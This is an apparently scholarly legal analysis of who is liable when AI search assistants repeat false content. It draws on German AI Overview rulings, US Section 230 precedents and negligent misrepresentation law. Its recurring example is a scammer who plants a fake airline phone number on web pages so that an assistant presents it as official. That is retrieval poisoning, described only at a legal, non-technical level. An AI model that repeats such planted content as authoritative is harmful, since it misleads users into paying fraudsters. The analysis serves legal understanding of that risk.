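Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, ruled in Google's favour in a case about AI Overviews and AI Mode (52 O 62/26 eV). The two decisions do conflict, but much more narrowly than law firms' commentary suggests. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presented them as two sides of an emerging debate, and SKW Schwarz wrote that they took different approaches.

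The claimant belonged to a group that makes branded perfumes. When users asked Google for "scent twins" of one of those perfumes, the AI answers listed cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. The claimant wanted an injunction for infringement of its EU trade marks. Its case did not depend on the answers being false, and people who ask for an imitation of a famous perfume presumably know the brand does not make it.

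An EU trade mark owner can stop others only from using the mark. According to the EU's Court of Justice, a defendant uses a mark only if it actively controls the use and makes the mark part of its own commercial communication. In 2010 the court held that Google did not itself use trade marks when it let advertisers choose them as keywords. A marketplace such as Amazon can itself be using a mark if shoppers might think that it, rather than an outside trader, is selling the goods.

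The Berlin judges thought it far-fetched that anyone would connect Google's search service with the perfumes in the answers in that way. Google had only created the technical conditions for other people's content to appear, so it had not used the marks and the claim failed. The ruling decides very little about false statements. A newspaper that wrongly reports that a perfume maker has gone bankrupt is making its own statement, even though it is not using the trade mark to sell anything.

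The claimant had also given up an argument that might have made the Berlin case more like the Munich one. Although it had sent Google a warning letter, it made clear in its application and two later submissions that it was not asking the court to decide whether Google had wrongly failed to act after learning of other people's infringements. The Berlin court therefore had no reason to apply the notice rule, while the publishers' complaints were an important part of the Munich case.

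The two courts disagree about how people read AI answers. The Berlin judges wrote that a reasonably attentive user recognises an AI Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. The Munich judges thought users see a complete answer and have no reason to check it. The courts also disagree about how much control Google has over the text. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google could influence the algorithms. The Berlin judges held that Google does not control the content, which depends on what other people have published, and that it has no influence over the choice of sources.

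That last statement is odd, since selecting and ranking sources is most of what a search engine does. The judges may have meant something narrower, because they added that nothing suggested Google preferred its advertisers' websites. Their broader wording will still be useful to any deployer that wants to call its assistant a search tool.

### Frankfurt, Hamburg and Aachen

Two earlier decisions took a similar approach to the Munich court. On 10 September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court (2-06 O 271/25) accepted that a wrong AI Overview could in principle be an unlawful obstruction under competition law. It dismissed a surgeon's claim because, as PPC Land reports, the summary was not false. On 23 September the Hamburg Regional Court (324 O 461/25) applied personality rights, which protect a person's or organisation's reputation, to the chatbot Grok's false statement that the campaign group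 Campact received taxpayers' money.

A year later the Aachen Regional Court followed the Munich court in a case about Google's AI Mode (8 O 268/26). According to Pfitzer (2026), *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, a colleague alerted a hospital doctor on 28 August 2026 to an AI Mode answer saying that the doctor had been suspended and had a criminal conviction. Those events concerned another former professor. The doctor complained the same day, but Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter on 15 September did not help. On 24 September the court prohibited Google from repeating the statements. It remarked that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false.

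Vetrugno, who wrote before the Aachen order, calls the German rulings a convergence. That seems fair on the question of who is liable for an AI system's own mistakes. However, none of these cases involved someone deliberately falsifying a source so that an assistant would repeat it.

### The airline case under the Munich reasoning

The finding that an AI Overview is Google's own statement applies well to the airline case. Instead of showing the traveller a forum post under a stranger's name, the assistant writes a sentence saying that a certain number is the airline's customer service line, and it chooses which number to give. A lawyer for the deployer would reply that a phone number can't be paraphrased, and that the Munich court relied on wording that the reviews did not contain. This argument is strongest when the planted page contains the phrase "official Emirates reservations number"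 and the assistant copies it. Even then, the assistant has answered the traveller's question directly and presented the claim of one page among many as the answer, much as the Munich Overview did when it began with "Yes".

The point that counted most in the Munich ruling was that the claims appeared in no source. This reasoning mostly doesn't help the traveller, because the scammer planted the number in a source. It would help if the assistant changed what the page said, for example by presenting a travel agency's own booking line as the airline's.

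The Munich judges thought that Google could discover its error by comparing the answer with the underlying pages, but that check would not catch a planted number either. It works for an invented link between two companies, but a number planted by a scammer would match the page it came from and look correct. An assistant would have to compare the number with the airline's own website, or at least notice that other pages give different numbers, as Perplexity did when Gizmodo asked it about Emirates.

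The Munich judgment leaves some room for a duty of that kind. The judges wrote that Google could *at least* compare an answer with its sources, and they held it against Google that nobody had tested the anonymous reviews. But the remark about reviews explained why Google had failed to prove damaging accusations true, which falls short of a general duty to verify contact details. The check in Aachen would be more useful, since an assistant that considered an airline's objection might well find the correct number, but somebody has to object first.

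The argument that victims have nobody else to sue is also weaker. The scammer wrote the false statement and is liable for it, even if the traveller can never collect. The Munich judges were worried about statements that had no other author, which is different from having an author who can't be found. If a search engine were liable whenever an author disappeared, the 2018 rule would make little sense, because people who publish web pages have always been able to hide.

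A court could therefore follow the Munich ruling and treat the number as the deployer's own statement, so the hosting exemption would not apply. It could also follow the Berlin ruling's description of a new search format and require notice before imposing liability. The Berlin approach would suit a case where the assistant faithfully repeated its source. In that respect, the Berlin facts are closer to the airline case than the Munich facts are.

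If liability requires notice, a traveller would have a much better case if someone had reported the number to Google before the traveller received it. The traveller learns that the number is false only after paying, but the airline or an earlier victim may have reported it already. General warnings, such as the Israeli researchers' report to Google, probably do not meet the German requirement of a specific notice unless they include the number.

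### Getting the money back

The claimants in the German cases were people and companies that the AI answers described or whose brands appeared in them, and they wanted the answers to stop. The traveller's position differs because the false statement was about the airline and the traveller wants $1,800.

The interferer rule leads to an order to stop, not to compensation, so the Munich court did not have to ask whether Google had been careless. Compensation under the German Civil Code's general tort rule requires fault, and the rule protects interests such as health, property and reputation. It does not protect money by itself, so it normally does not cover a pure economic loss like the traveller's.

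The airline could bring a claim like the publishers' in Munich. The court there rejected one of their complaints, about a supposed link with a debt collection agency, because the statement was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true and the publishers had not shown that it was false. A wrong phone number is not an insult either, so the airline would probably have to prove it wrong, which it could easily do by showing which numbers are its own. It would also have to persuade the court that the wrong number harms its standing as a business, which is plausible if the people answering the phone are stealing from its customers. If the airline won an injunction, it would protect only later callers.

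German unfair competition law may offer the traveller more. Since 2022 it has allowed consumers to claim damages when a business's careless and unfair commercial practice leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Berlin judgment is an obstacle, because the judges held that Google's answers increased the perfume sellers' sales only as a side effect, since Google earned nothing from naming them and had no part in their business. A deployer could use the same argument about an airline booking. The traveller would have to reply that the answer promotes the assistant itself, a point no court in these cases had to decide.

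Australian law fits the traveller's problem better. People who lose money through misleading conduct can claim damages without proving carelessness, under the same prohibition the regulator relied on in *Google v ACCC*. The traveller would still have to show that the deployer made the false statement or adopted it. Google won in 2013 because advertisers had written the messages and users could tell. In the airline case, the assistant wrote the sentence, and the scammer hid the number's source by posing as the airline. The deployer would answer that it passed the number on without endorsing it, and would point to its links and to any warning that AI can make mistakes. A general warning gives the user much less information than a label that identifies an advertisement.

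## Platform immunity in the United States

If the traveller in the airline case sues in the United States, the deployer will probably rely on Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. American judges, like the Munich court, must decide whose information the assistant's answer contains. But they often decide this before anyone has produced evidence, and a deployer that wins on this never has to show what care it took.

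*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an August 2026 briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the statute's application to AI products that summarise or transform content as "an issue of first impression", meaning that no court had yet settled it. The best guides are two groups of older disputes. Search engines that displayed scammers' details have usually won, while Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has had mixed results over scam advertisements that its AI tools allegedly helped to write.

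### What the statute protects

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York ruling against the online service Prodigy. Prodigy had deleted some offensive messages from its boards, and the court concluded that this made it the publisher of the messages it left up, including a libellous one. A service that deleted nothing would have been safer. Prodigy received more than 60,000 messages a day and could not read them all, so the ruling gave it a good reason to stop moderating.

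The main provision, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, protects a defendant from a claim only if three conditions hold. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", the claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information must come from another "information content provider".

An assistant should easily meet the condition about the type of service. The definition covers any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server, and courts have long applied it to search engines. It also covers suppliers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which describes an AI summary well. A deployer will quote those words, but they only help establish who can claim the protection. A newspaper's website is an interactive computer service too, and the newspaper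 is still liable for its own articles.

A claim treats a service as a publisher, whatever the claim is called, if it is based on something publishers do, such as choosing, checking or removing other people's material. If the traveller argues that the deployer was negligent because it did not verify a number on somebody else's page, a court will probably treat this as a complaint about publishing.

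In the United States, a service can remain immune even if it learns that someone else's content is false and leaves it up. In Germany, a specific complaint about an ordinary search result can oblige Google to act. An earlier victim's report of the scam number would therefore help the traveller much less in the United States than in Germany.

Most of the argument about assistants concerns the remaining condition, that the information was "provided by another". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a false statement can have two providers. A deployer that helped to develop the statement loses its immunity even if a scammer started the fraud.

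Section 230's exceptions, such as those for federal criminal law and intellectual property, do not cover an ordinary state-law claim for money lost to a scam. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state law, so California's AB 316, which prevents a defendant from blaming an autonomous AI, cannot remove federal immunity where it applies.

### Material contribution

American courts treat a service as having helped to develop unlawful content if it materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski gave the leading explanation of this test in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), writing for a majority of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

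Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted one. Before they could search or post, subscribers had to give their sex and sexual orientation, say whether they would bring children, and state their preferences for a roommate on the same points. The company wrote the questions and the menus of possible answers, displayed subscribers' answers on profile pages, and used them to decide which listings each subscriber saw. Two fair housing groups sued the company for unlawful discrimination.

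The company had no immunity for the questions, because it wrote them. The majority held that it had also helped to develop the answers, because it required subscribers to give them and chose the options. It also had no immunity for a search system that used those answers to hide listings. The site had an "Additional Comments" box as well, where some subscribers asked for roommates of a particular race. But the company was immune for those comments, because it published them as written and had not asked for anything discriminatory.

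Kozinski gave an example that is useful for thinking about assistants. A website operator who corrects the spelling of a user's message or shortens it keeps the immunity, but one who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork" loses it, because that small edit creates the libel. Immunity depends much more on the connection between the change and the harm than on the amount of rewriting.

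The opinion also offers deployers plenty of support. Kozinski wrote that ordinary search engines do not develop unlawful content just by answering searches, and that judges should resolve close cases in favour of immunity, because otherwise websites would have to fight expensive lawsuits over every clever theory of how they had encouraged someone else's wrongdoing. Three of the eleven judges thought the majority had already gone too far in limiting immunity. They complained that its test gave companies no clear line to follow, and the word "material" does leave a lot of room for disagreement.

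### Scam locksmiths on the map

The most important precedent on scammers' contact details concerns locksmiths. People who are locked out tend to call the closest locksmith, so scam locksmiths falsely claim to be local on hundreds or thousands of websites. They also use local phone numbers that may connect to a call centre far away.

Fourteen companies that described themselves as legitimate locksmiths sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo for false advertising, fraud and abuse of monopoly power, among other claims. They alleged that the three companies knowingly filled their search results with false listings so that real locksmiths would have to buy advertisements to be seen. The trial court dismissed the case, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the dismissal in June 2019. Chief Judge Merrick Garland wrote the opinion in *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC*.

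The locksmiths accepted that the search engines were immune for simply showing the scammers' websites. They objected more strongly to the maps, where the search engines had turned the scammers' claims into pins. Some scammers had given an exact street address. Garland compared turning that address into a pin with showing a user as a dot on a map after the user's phone sends its location. In both situations the search engine presents someone else's information in another form.

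The harder example was a scammer whose website gave no address, only a claim to serve the Washington area and a phone number with the local 202 area code. According to the locksmiths, the search engine then placed the map pin at an arbitrary spot within that area, so the map showed a more precise location than the scammer had given.

Garland still found the search engines immune, because the scammer's information limited where they could place the pin and their algorithm was neutral, treating honest and dishonest locksmiths alike. The locksmiths had alleged that scammers "tricked Google", which tended to support the view that its system was neutral.

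This is a strong precedent in a deployer's favor. A search engine could add a location that appeared in no source and keep its immunity, so an assistant that copies a phone number exactly seems even more likely to be protected. The comparison is imperfect, because an assistant may make a scammer's claim to be an airline much more believable, while a map pin in roughly the right city does little to support a claim to be local.

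Garland also limited the ruling, noting in a footnote that Section 230 does not necessarily protect all information that a service derives from other people's information. At the hearing, the search engines had suggested that they would be immune even if they made up locksmiths' addresses entirely. Garland rejected this "remarkable suggestion" because nobody else would have provided the invented addresses.

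On appeal, the locksmiths argued that the search engines moved the same scammer's pin so that it appeared close to each person who searched. The court did not consider this allegation because the locksmiths had not included it in their complaint. The allegation is potentially important because moving the pin in this way would have been much more like an assistant fitting its answer to the user's question.

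### A misleading snippet and a false helpline

Colin O'Kroley sued for $19.2 trillion after he searched for his own name on Google and found it next to the words "indecency with a child" in a snippet, the short extract under a search result. He had never been involved in such a case. The linked page summarised Texas court decisions, and his unrelated case came right after one about child indecency. The page made this clear, but the snippet showed only the end of the first entry and the start of his, separated by an ellipsis.

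O'Kroley lost his case against Google. Judge Jeffrey Sutton (2016), in *Colin O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc, et al*, wrote for the federal appeals court in Cincinnati that automated changes such as removing spaces and altering the font were part of a publisher's normal work. Nor was Google liable for leaving the result up after O'Kroley complained. O'Kroley's best argument was that the ellipsis had created the false connection, but Sutton replied that Google had reproduced the ellipsis from the source. Sutton did not say whether Google would have been liable if it had added the ellipsis itself, but his answer suggests that the ellipsis's origin can matter.

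A New York case from 2023 has almost the same facts as the airline case, except that the number appeared in an advertisement. In October 2021 Robyn Ynfante searched Google for "ebay customer service number" and called the number in an advertisement at the top of the results. It belonged to scammers. Ynfante gave them his account information, and they made purchases in his name and obtained his home address and Social Security number. Representing himself, he sued Google for negligence and false advertising and asked for $8 million.

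In *Ynfante v. Google LLC* (2023), District Judge John Koeltl dismissed the complaint under Section 230 but gave Ynfante 30 days to ask permission to file a revised one. Ynfante had pointed out that Google reviewed advertisements and told users they should feel confident that the advertisements were not fraudulent. Koeltl thought that the claims were still about Google's decision to publish the scammer's advertisement, and that a duty to "vet and verify" it would be a publisher's duty.

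Ynfante also argued that Google had helped to develop the advertisement by putting it at the top of the page and labelling it "Ad". Koeltl disagreed, because the label only showed users that it was an advertisement. That reasoning is persuasive, but it would not work for an assistant that adds the label "official" because, unlike "Ad", that label gives readers less reason to be careful.

Google also won *Zenon v. Google*, which involved a complaint about a dishonest business. According to *Notice of Removal* (Margo and Prasad, 2023), written by Google's lawyers, and later court papers, Samantina Zenon found Reckon Media through a sponsored Google result and paid it $2,800 to create a Wikipedia page that never appeared. She said Google had refused to investigate. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes the New York City Civil Court's March 2024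 ruling. The court noted that Google had taken money for the advertisement and had not removed or changed it, but considered these to be editorial decisions that Section 230 protects.

Neither Ynfante nor Zenon alleged that Google had written any of the scammer's words. If an AI assistant had answered Ynfante's question instead, he could have made that allegation.

### Advertisements that Meta's AI helped to write

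Three lawsuits against Meta have tested whether Section 230 protects a platform when its own software shapes a scam. In *Forrest v. Meta*, Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued over fraudulent advertisements that used his likeness. In June 2024 a federal court in northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court relied on Meta's role in how the advertisements looked and on tools that made users more likely to engage with them.

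On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court decided two more cases, with opposite results. The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* had lost money in a "pump and dump", a scheme in which fraudsters talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings. The advertisements appeared to show well-known people, such as Kevin O'Leary of the television programme *Shark Tank*, promoting private groups for stock tips. Some promised daily returns of 30 to 40%.

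In *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) explains that the Bouck complaint described three of Meta's tools in detail. Flexible Format chooses the images and layout that are likely to perform best. Dynamic Creative combines an advertiser's pictures and text in new ways. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and alter images. A Reuters journalist had tried Advantage+ Creative by asking for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool produced that promise and added others, including an offer to help people tired of "living paycheck to paycheck" with a "proven system".

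Seeborg considered this enough to defeat Meta's immunity for now, because Meta's software had written the new sentences, even though the scammers may have inspired them. According to the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes, he did not accept that the tools were neutral merely because they offered advertisers a menu of options. He allowed claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud to continue.

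The claimants in *Suddeth v. Meta* were financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated in similar advertisements. They mainly alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements to more people. *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats this allegation as an attempt to hold Meta liable for content that other people had produced on their own. Meta's system had helped the scam reach its victims but had not written the lies. Judge Seeborg dismissed the complaint and allowed the claimants to amend it.

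The results differed because the two groups made different allegations. Neither group had to prove its allegations at that stage, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. No court has found that Meta's AI wrote the words that persuaded anyone in *Bouck* to invest.

The Bouck claimants got past Section 230 but then lost under another federal law. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 blocks many state-law claims over lies that led people to buy shares, and Meta argued that the case was such a claim if Meta itself had made the false statements. Seeborg dismissed the case on that ground on 11 June, and in July another judge did the same to two similar lawsuits. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, calls this a "switcheroo" because the argument that gets claimants past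 Section 230 then defeats their case.

The 1998 law would not affect someone who paid for a flight change. But a traveller who avoids Section 230 by arguing that the deployer made the false statement must still satisfy the ordinary rules on liability for false statements, which are hard to meet when the only loss is money.

### Does it matter that the tool is neutral?

Goldman suggests that *Bouck* could apply broadly. On one reading, Section 230 does not cover anything new that a generative model writes, but it still covers material the model copies word for word from its index or from the user. Most of what assistants write would then be unprotected, with an important exception for phone numbers.

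Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, think the Bouck ruling is hard to reconcile with earlier cases. They argue that a generative tool depends on what the user types and works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers, so if that neutrality protected older tools, it should protect this one. They also say Seeborg did not need to call the advertisements Meta's own creation, because finding that Meta had materially contributed to them would have been enough to deny immunity. The difference could matter a great deal, since someone who creates a false advertisement may be liable without knowing it is false, while someone who only helps usually has to know about the fraud.

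The neutrality argument answers complaints about ranking or distribution well, but it is less convincing when software adds a false statement. A program that made up locksmiths' addresses at random would treat every locksmith equally, yet Garland would still have denied immunity for those addresses. In *Marshall's Locksmith*, immunity required both a neutral algorithm and map pins that stayed close to what the scammers had supplied. An assistant may well treat airlines and impostors alike, but a court would still need to compare its answer with its sources.

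An assistant's deployer has a weaker defence than Meta in some respects and a stronger one in others. In *Bouck*, the scammers themselves used Meta's tool to request persuasive advertisements, and they could choose which version to run. In the airline case, the user is the victim, and no advertiser approves the assistant's sentence before the traveller reads it, so the sentence looks more like the deployer's own. On the other hand, Seeborg thought the *Bouck* advertisements were so absurd that a jury could infer that Meta knew about the fraud when it reviewed them. Nobody asked the assistant for an obviously fraudulent sales pitch, and a false phone number looks just like a real one.

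*Bouck* does not bind other judges, and other courts have set different limits on immunity. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia denied TikTok immunity for recommending a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, although another user had made the video. If the statute does not protect a platform's choice of what to show someone, an assistant that picks one phone number from several might have no protection even when it copies the number exactly. Seeborg took the opposite view of recommendations in *Suddeth*, in line with the Ninth Circuit. The appeals court in New York had also protected Facebook's recommendations. The traveller's chances could therefore depend on where the case is heard.

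Congress could remove the uncertainty. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude claims about generative AI from Section 230, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. In August 2026 Crowell & Moring still expected the courts to settle the matter.

### Three versions of the airline case

Suppose a planted page says "Airline reservations" followed by a phone number, and the assistant copies the line exactly. The deployer has the better case. It can argue that the scammer provided both the number and the claim that it belonged to the airline, and that the assistant changed this information less than the search engines changed the locksmiths' locations. The facts of *Ynfante* are also very similar.

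The traveller's best reply is that the assistant answered a question rather than showing a search result. It chose one number and left out the signs that the number came from an unreliable page. In 2025, a federal court in California made a somewhat similar point about LiveRamp, which allegedly builds profiles of people from data it collects. Goldman's roundup quotes the court's finding that LiveRamp was responsible for those profiles. But a profile assembled from many sources contains more new material than a single copied phone number. O'Kroley's snippet had also lost its context, and Google still won. The traveller would probably lose outside the courts that follow *Anderson*.

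Now suppose the assistant calls the same number "the airline's official customer service line", but none of the pages it retrieved used the word "official". The traveller can compare adding that word to deleting "not". The label makes the caller more likely to trust the number, so it contributes directly to the deception. Courts have also treated a person's own comment differently from the post it accompanies. A state senator had reposted a false accusation about a shooting and added a caption about violent illegal immigrants. In October 2025 a federal court in Missouri let a claim against the senator proceed because Section 230 did not protect the senator's own words.

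The deployer would answer that the scammer was already pretending to be the airline, and that by calling the number "official" the assistant repeated that lie a little more firmly, much as a map pin made a vague claim of being local more exact. If the traveller had asked for the "official number", the deployer could add that the assistant took the word from the question. Since Kozinski told judges to resolve close cases in favour of immunity, the deployer would also argue that a single adjective should not be enough to defeat it.

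That defence is reasonable if the page clearly claimed to belong to the airline. It is much weaker if the page described an independent booking agency and the assistant presented the agency's number as the airline's own. The assistant would then have added the false connection itself, and the comparison with the missing "not" would be almost exact. The British Airways answer that Aurascape's researchers received may be an example, if the pages behind it connected the number only with Emirates.

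To use this argument, the traveller needs to know what the sources said. The deployer may have a record of the pages its assistant retrieved, but a claimant normally gets such records only after the case has survived a motion to dismiss. Koeltl told Ynfante that a new complaint would need specific and plausible allegations that Google had contributed to the content. A traveller with a screenshot of the answer and copies of the linked pages could make such allegations, but someone who only remembers hearing that the number was official probably could not. The Reuters test in *Bouck* suggests that independent testing can help to supply the missing evidence, although this is harder when an assistant answers differently each time.

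If the assistant invented the number, the deployer should lose its immunity. Garland said as much about invented addresses, and phone numbers seem no different. The deployer could argue that a model learns from other people's writing, so all its output derives from information provided by others. That would make the immunity almost unlimited, and Garland warned in a footnote against assuming that all derived information is protected. The traveller would therefore have a good answer to a Section 230 defence, but, like the Munich court's reasoning, it applies to invented numbers, which seldom lead people to send money to a thief.

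Crowell & Moring advises companies to keep AI output close to the user content it comes from and to document the connection. This is sensible legal advice, but it would do little for the traveller, because an assistant that follows its sources faithfully will also copy a planted number.

### The shop and the office assistant

In the retailer case, an American shop could have a defence that Air Canada and Aesthetify did not. Section 230 protects any provider of an interactive computer service, including a shop that lets customers post reviews. The shop would almost certainly be immune for the review itself, as Roommates.com was for its "Additional Comments". It could then argue that its chatbot merely passed on what the reviewer had written.

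The customer has a stronger reply than the traveller. The reviewer had no authority to say how the shop pays refunds. The shop's chatbot adds that authority when it gives the number as an instruction from the shop, and that authority makes the false number convincing. Crowell & Moring lists AI summaries of user reviews among the outputs that courts may treat as new content.

The invoice case raises the question of whether the scammer provided the bank details for publication, an issue Kozinski discussed when explaining an earlier decision, *Batzel v. Smith*. The editor of an email newsletter had published a tip accusing someone of owning stolen art. The editor's immunity depended partly on whether the sender had offered the tip for publication online. If the editor did not believe the sender had, the decision to publish was the editor's own. A scammer who plants an airline number on a public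 website clearly wants people to see it. A forged email to one firm is a private message, so the firm could argue that the scammer had not provided it for publication. The deployer would reply that the assistant showed the bank details to the people the scammer meant to deceive. *Batzel* concerned publication to the world, and it may not help much when an assistant reports a firm's own email back to the firm.

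The deployer would have more trouble claiming immunity if the assistant changed the supplier's account details and sent the $48,000 itself. The firm could then base its claim on the payment, which is not an act of publishing. A federal court in Louisiana drew a similar distinction in September 2025, when it upheld New Orleans rules that stopped Airbnb from collecting fees on bookings of unregistered properties. The court held that the rules concerned Airbnb's work as a booking agent, not its publication of other people's listings. Goldman disagrees with that decision, and a court in Nevada had sided with Airbnb against somewhat different rules eleven days earlier. But those rules depended on information in listings that Airbnb published, whereas the firm's claim would concern a transfer of money, which search engines do not make.

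## Negligent misrepresentation: care, reliance and the scammer's part

A victim who gets past Section 230, or who sues in a country with no such law, still has to show that giving the wrong answer was a tort. The most natural claim is negligent misrepresentation, which Moffatt used to win against Air Canada. Unlike most negligence claims, it can cover pure economic loss, but courts have kept it narrow.

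### Why a careless answer can create liability

The leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), arose from a bank reference. An advertising agency had placed orders for a client, Easipower, on terms that made the agency liable for the cost. It had its bank ask Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, whether the client was financially sound. Heller gave a favourable reference free of charge but, according to isurv's *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*, stipulated that it was "without responsibility". Easipower went into liquidation, and the case note *Hedley Byrne Heller* puts the agency's loss at £17,000.

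The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a careless statement could create liability for financial loss without a contract if the two sides had a "special relationship". Skrine's *Mind Your Words* explains that Lord Reid thought such a relationship could arise when one side relied on the other to take reasonable care and the other knew it, or ought to have known. A person in that position can decline to answer, or answer with a warning that they accept no responsibility, but if they answer without one, they take on a duty to be careful. Heller won because it had given a warning.

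The choice Lord Reid described also explains why this tort can cover pure economic loss despite the usual worry about unlimited claims. Someone who answers a particular person for a known purpose could have stayed silent, and can see roughly who might claim and for what.

Many American states follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The claimant must show that the defendant supplied false information to guide others in their business transactions, and did so in the course of business or in a transaction in which it had a financial interest. The claimant must also show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information, and that the claimant lost money by justifiably relying on it. The defendant is liable only to the person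 or limited group it meant to guide, or knew the recipient meant to guide. The loss must also come from the transaction the defendant meant to influence, or knew the recipient meant to influence, or from a very similar one.

A deployer that offers free answers is still acting in the course of business, so it matters little that the traveller didn't pay for the assistant. The words "business transactions" may be a bigger obstacle. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *Allen v. Steele* (2011), a lawyer had allegedly given false information at a first meeting about a possible lawsuit. The claim failed because a lawsuit is not a business transaction. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Negligent Misrepresentation Does Not Apply to Prospective Client’s Negligence Lawsuit* interprets the ruling as requiring the information to serve the claimant's business or commercial purposes. A firm paying a supplier easily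 meets that condition. A traveller changing a holiday flight is buying something, but not for a business, and a Colorado judge could reasonably decide either way.

### A newspaper or an adviser?

The limit on who can sue is the biggest obstacle in the airline case. Massachusetts's highest court explained this limit in *Nycal v. KPMG* (1998), which the Berkman Klein Center's *Economic Harm* reprints. KPMG's audit report on a company called Gulf appeared in Gulf's annual report. Nycal said it had relied on the audit when it bought about 35% of Gulf for $16 million in cash and $18 million in Nycal shares. Gulf went bankrupt two years later. The court held that KPMG owed Nycal no duty because the firm had not known about Nycal or the purchase when it published the audit.

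The court rejected a wider rule that would have protected every foreseeable reader. An accountant owes a duty only if they know that a limited group will rely on the report and which transaction it is meant to influence, but they need not know the names of the people in the group. For example, an accountant who knows that a client will use the accounts to borrow $50,000 from some bank owes a duty to whichever bank makes the loan. If the client names one bank and then goes to another without telling the accountant, the second bank has no claim.

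Courts have been even more protective of those who publish information to the public. A New York judge decided in 1921 that an investor who saw a false report on a stock ticker could not sue the news service, and New York courts were still stating that rule in 2004. *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987) applied it to a computer service a little like an early assistant. Daniel, an investor, was one of more than 200,000 subscribers, who could type in requests and have the service search for matching news at $3 a minute. An article about the Canadian company Husky Oil gave prices in Canadian dollars without labelling them as such, and Daniel said he lost money as a result.

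Judge Lewis Friedman dismissed the claim. He thought Daniel's relationship with Dow Jones was "functionally identical" to a newspaper buyer's, even though Daniel paid for the service and it responded to his requests.

In *First Equity Corporation of Florida v. Standard & Poor's Corporation*, Winter (1989) extended similar protection to a specialist publisher. Standard & Poor's sold summaries of companies' finances to more than 7,500 subscribers, including the investment bank First Equity. One summary seemed to mean that holders of certain Pan Am bonds would receive accrued interest in a situation where the actual terms gave them none. First Equity and a client relied on it and estimated their losses at more than $37,000 and $228,000. Winter, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, held that the publisher was not liable for a negligent mistake, because even careful summaries contain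 errors and the number of possible claimants was huge.

Search engines may have benefited from the same rule. *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* (2011) discusses losses that followed when a Google search tool put the wrong date on a news story. The paper considers it clear that nobody was legally liable, because almost every American state would bar an ordinary negligence claim for purely financial losses, and the protection for suppliers of information would defeat a misrepresentation claim.

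An assistant writes its answer after the user asks, and the question often reveals what the answer is for. Dow Jones's article existed before Daniel asked for it, and every subscriber could read the same words. A traveller who types "I need to change my flight tomorrow, what number do I call?" has identified both the person who will rely on the answer and the transaction. An accountant who knew that much would owe a duty under *Nycal*. A deployer would say that its assistant is only a newer version of Dow Jones's service, and would correctly point out that it answers an enormous public, searches when a user asks, and may give thousands of people the same planted number. Friedman wrote that new technology needs no new rule "if the substance of a transaction has not changed", but an assistant arguably does change the substance.

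The deployer can reply that nobody at the company read the question. *Nycal* requires actual knowledge, so a court would have to decide whether a company knows what its software has received. If the assistant's answers are treated as the company's own, as German courts have done, it would be odd to say that the questions never reached the company. The number of possible claimants is still a serious difficulty. Each traveller can claim only what they paid an impostor, far less than an investor might risk by relying on an audit, but nobody can say in advance how many travellers there will be.

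In *First Equity*, the bank had telephoned one of the publisher's editors, who said he would "go on that assumption" if the summary was correct. Winter held that the reply added nothing to the published text, because the editor had made it conditional. A deployer could make the same argument if its assistant gave an equally cautious answer. But if a user asks whether the number is really the airline's and the assistant replies that it is the official line, the deployer has no such condition to rely on, which helps the user's claim.

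Courts have made exceptions to the protection for publishers. Friedman mentioned rulings that the US government must take care when it publishes nautical and aviation charts, and a California case in which the publisher Hearst could be liable for putting its seal of approval on a product. The word "official" beside a phone number is rather like that seal, though the California claimant had suffered a physical injury. The results for credit rating agencies are mixed. According to Steptoe's *Negligent Misrepresentation Claims to Proceed Against Rating Agencies, Morgan Stanley*, a federal judge allowed investors' claims over two investment vehicles to continue in 2012. According to New York Appellate Digest's *Fraud Action Based Upon Statements of Opinion Properly Pled* (2015), a state appeals court rejected a similar claim because the investor had not alleged a close enough relationship.

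Friedman also relied on the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects speech and the press. In his view, a publisher of false news that harms nobody's reputation is liable only if it knew the news was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Deployers will want the same protection for their assistants, but they cannot count on getting it. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, points out that a judge in a case about a teenager's death was not persuaded that a language model's words are speech.

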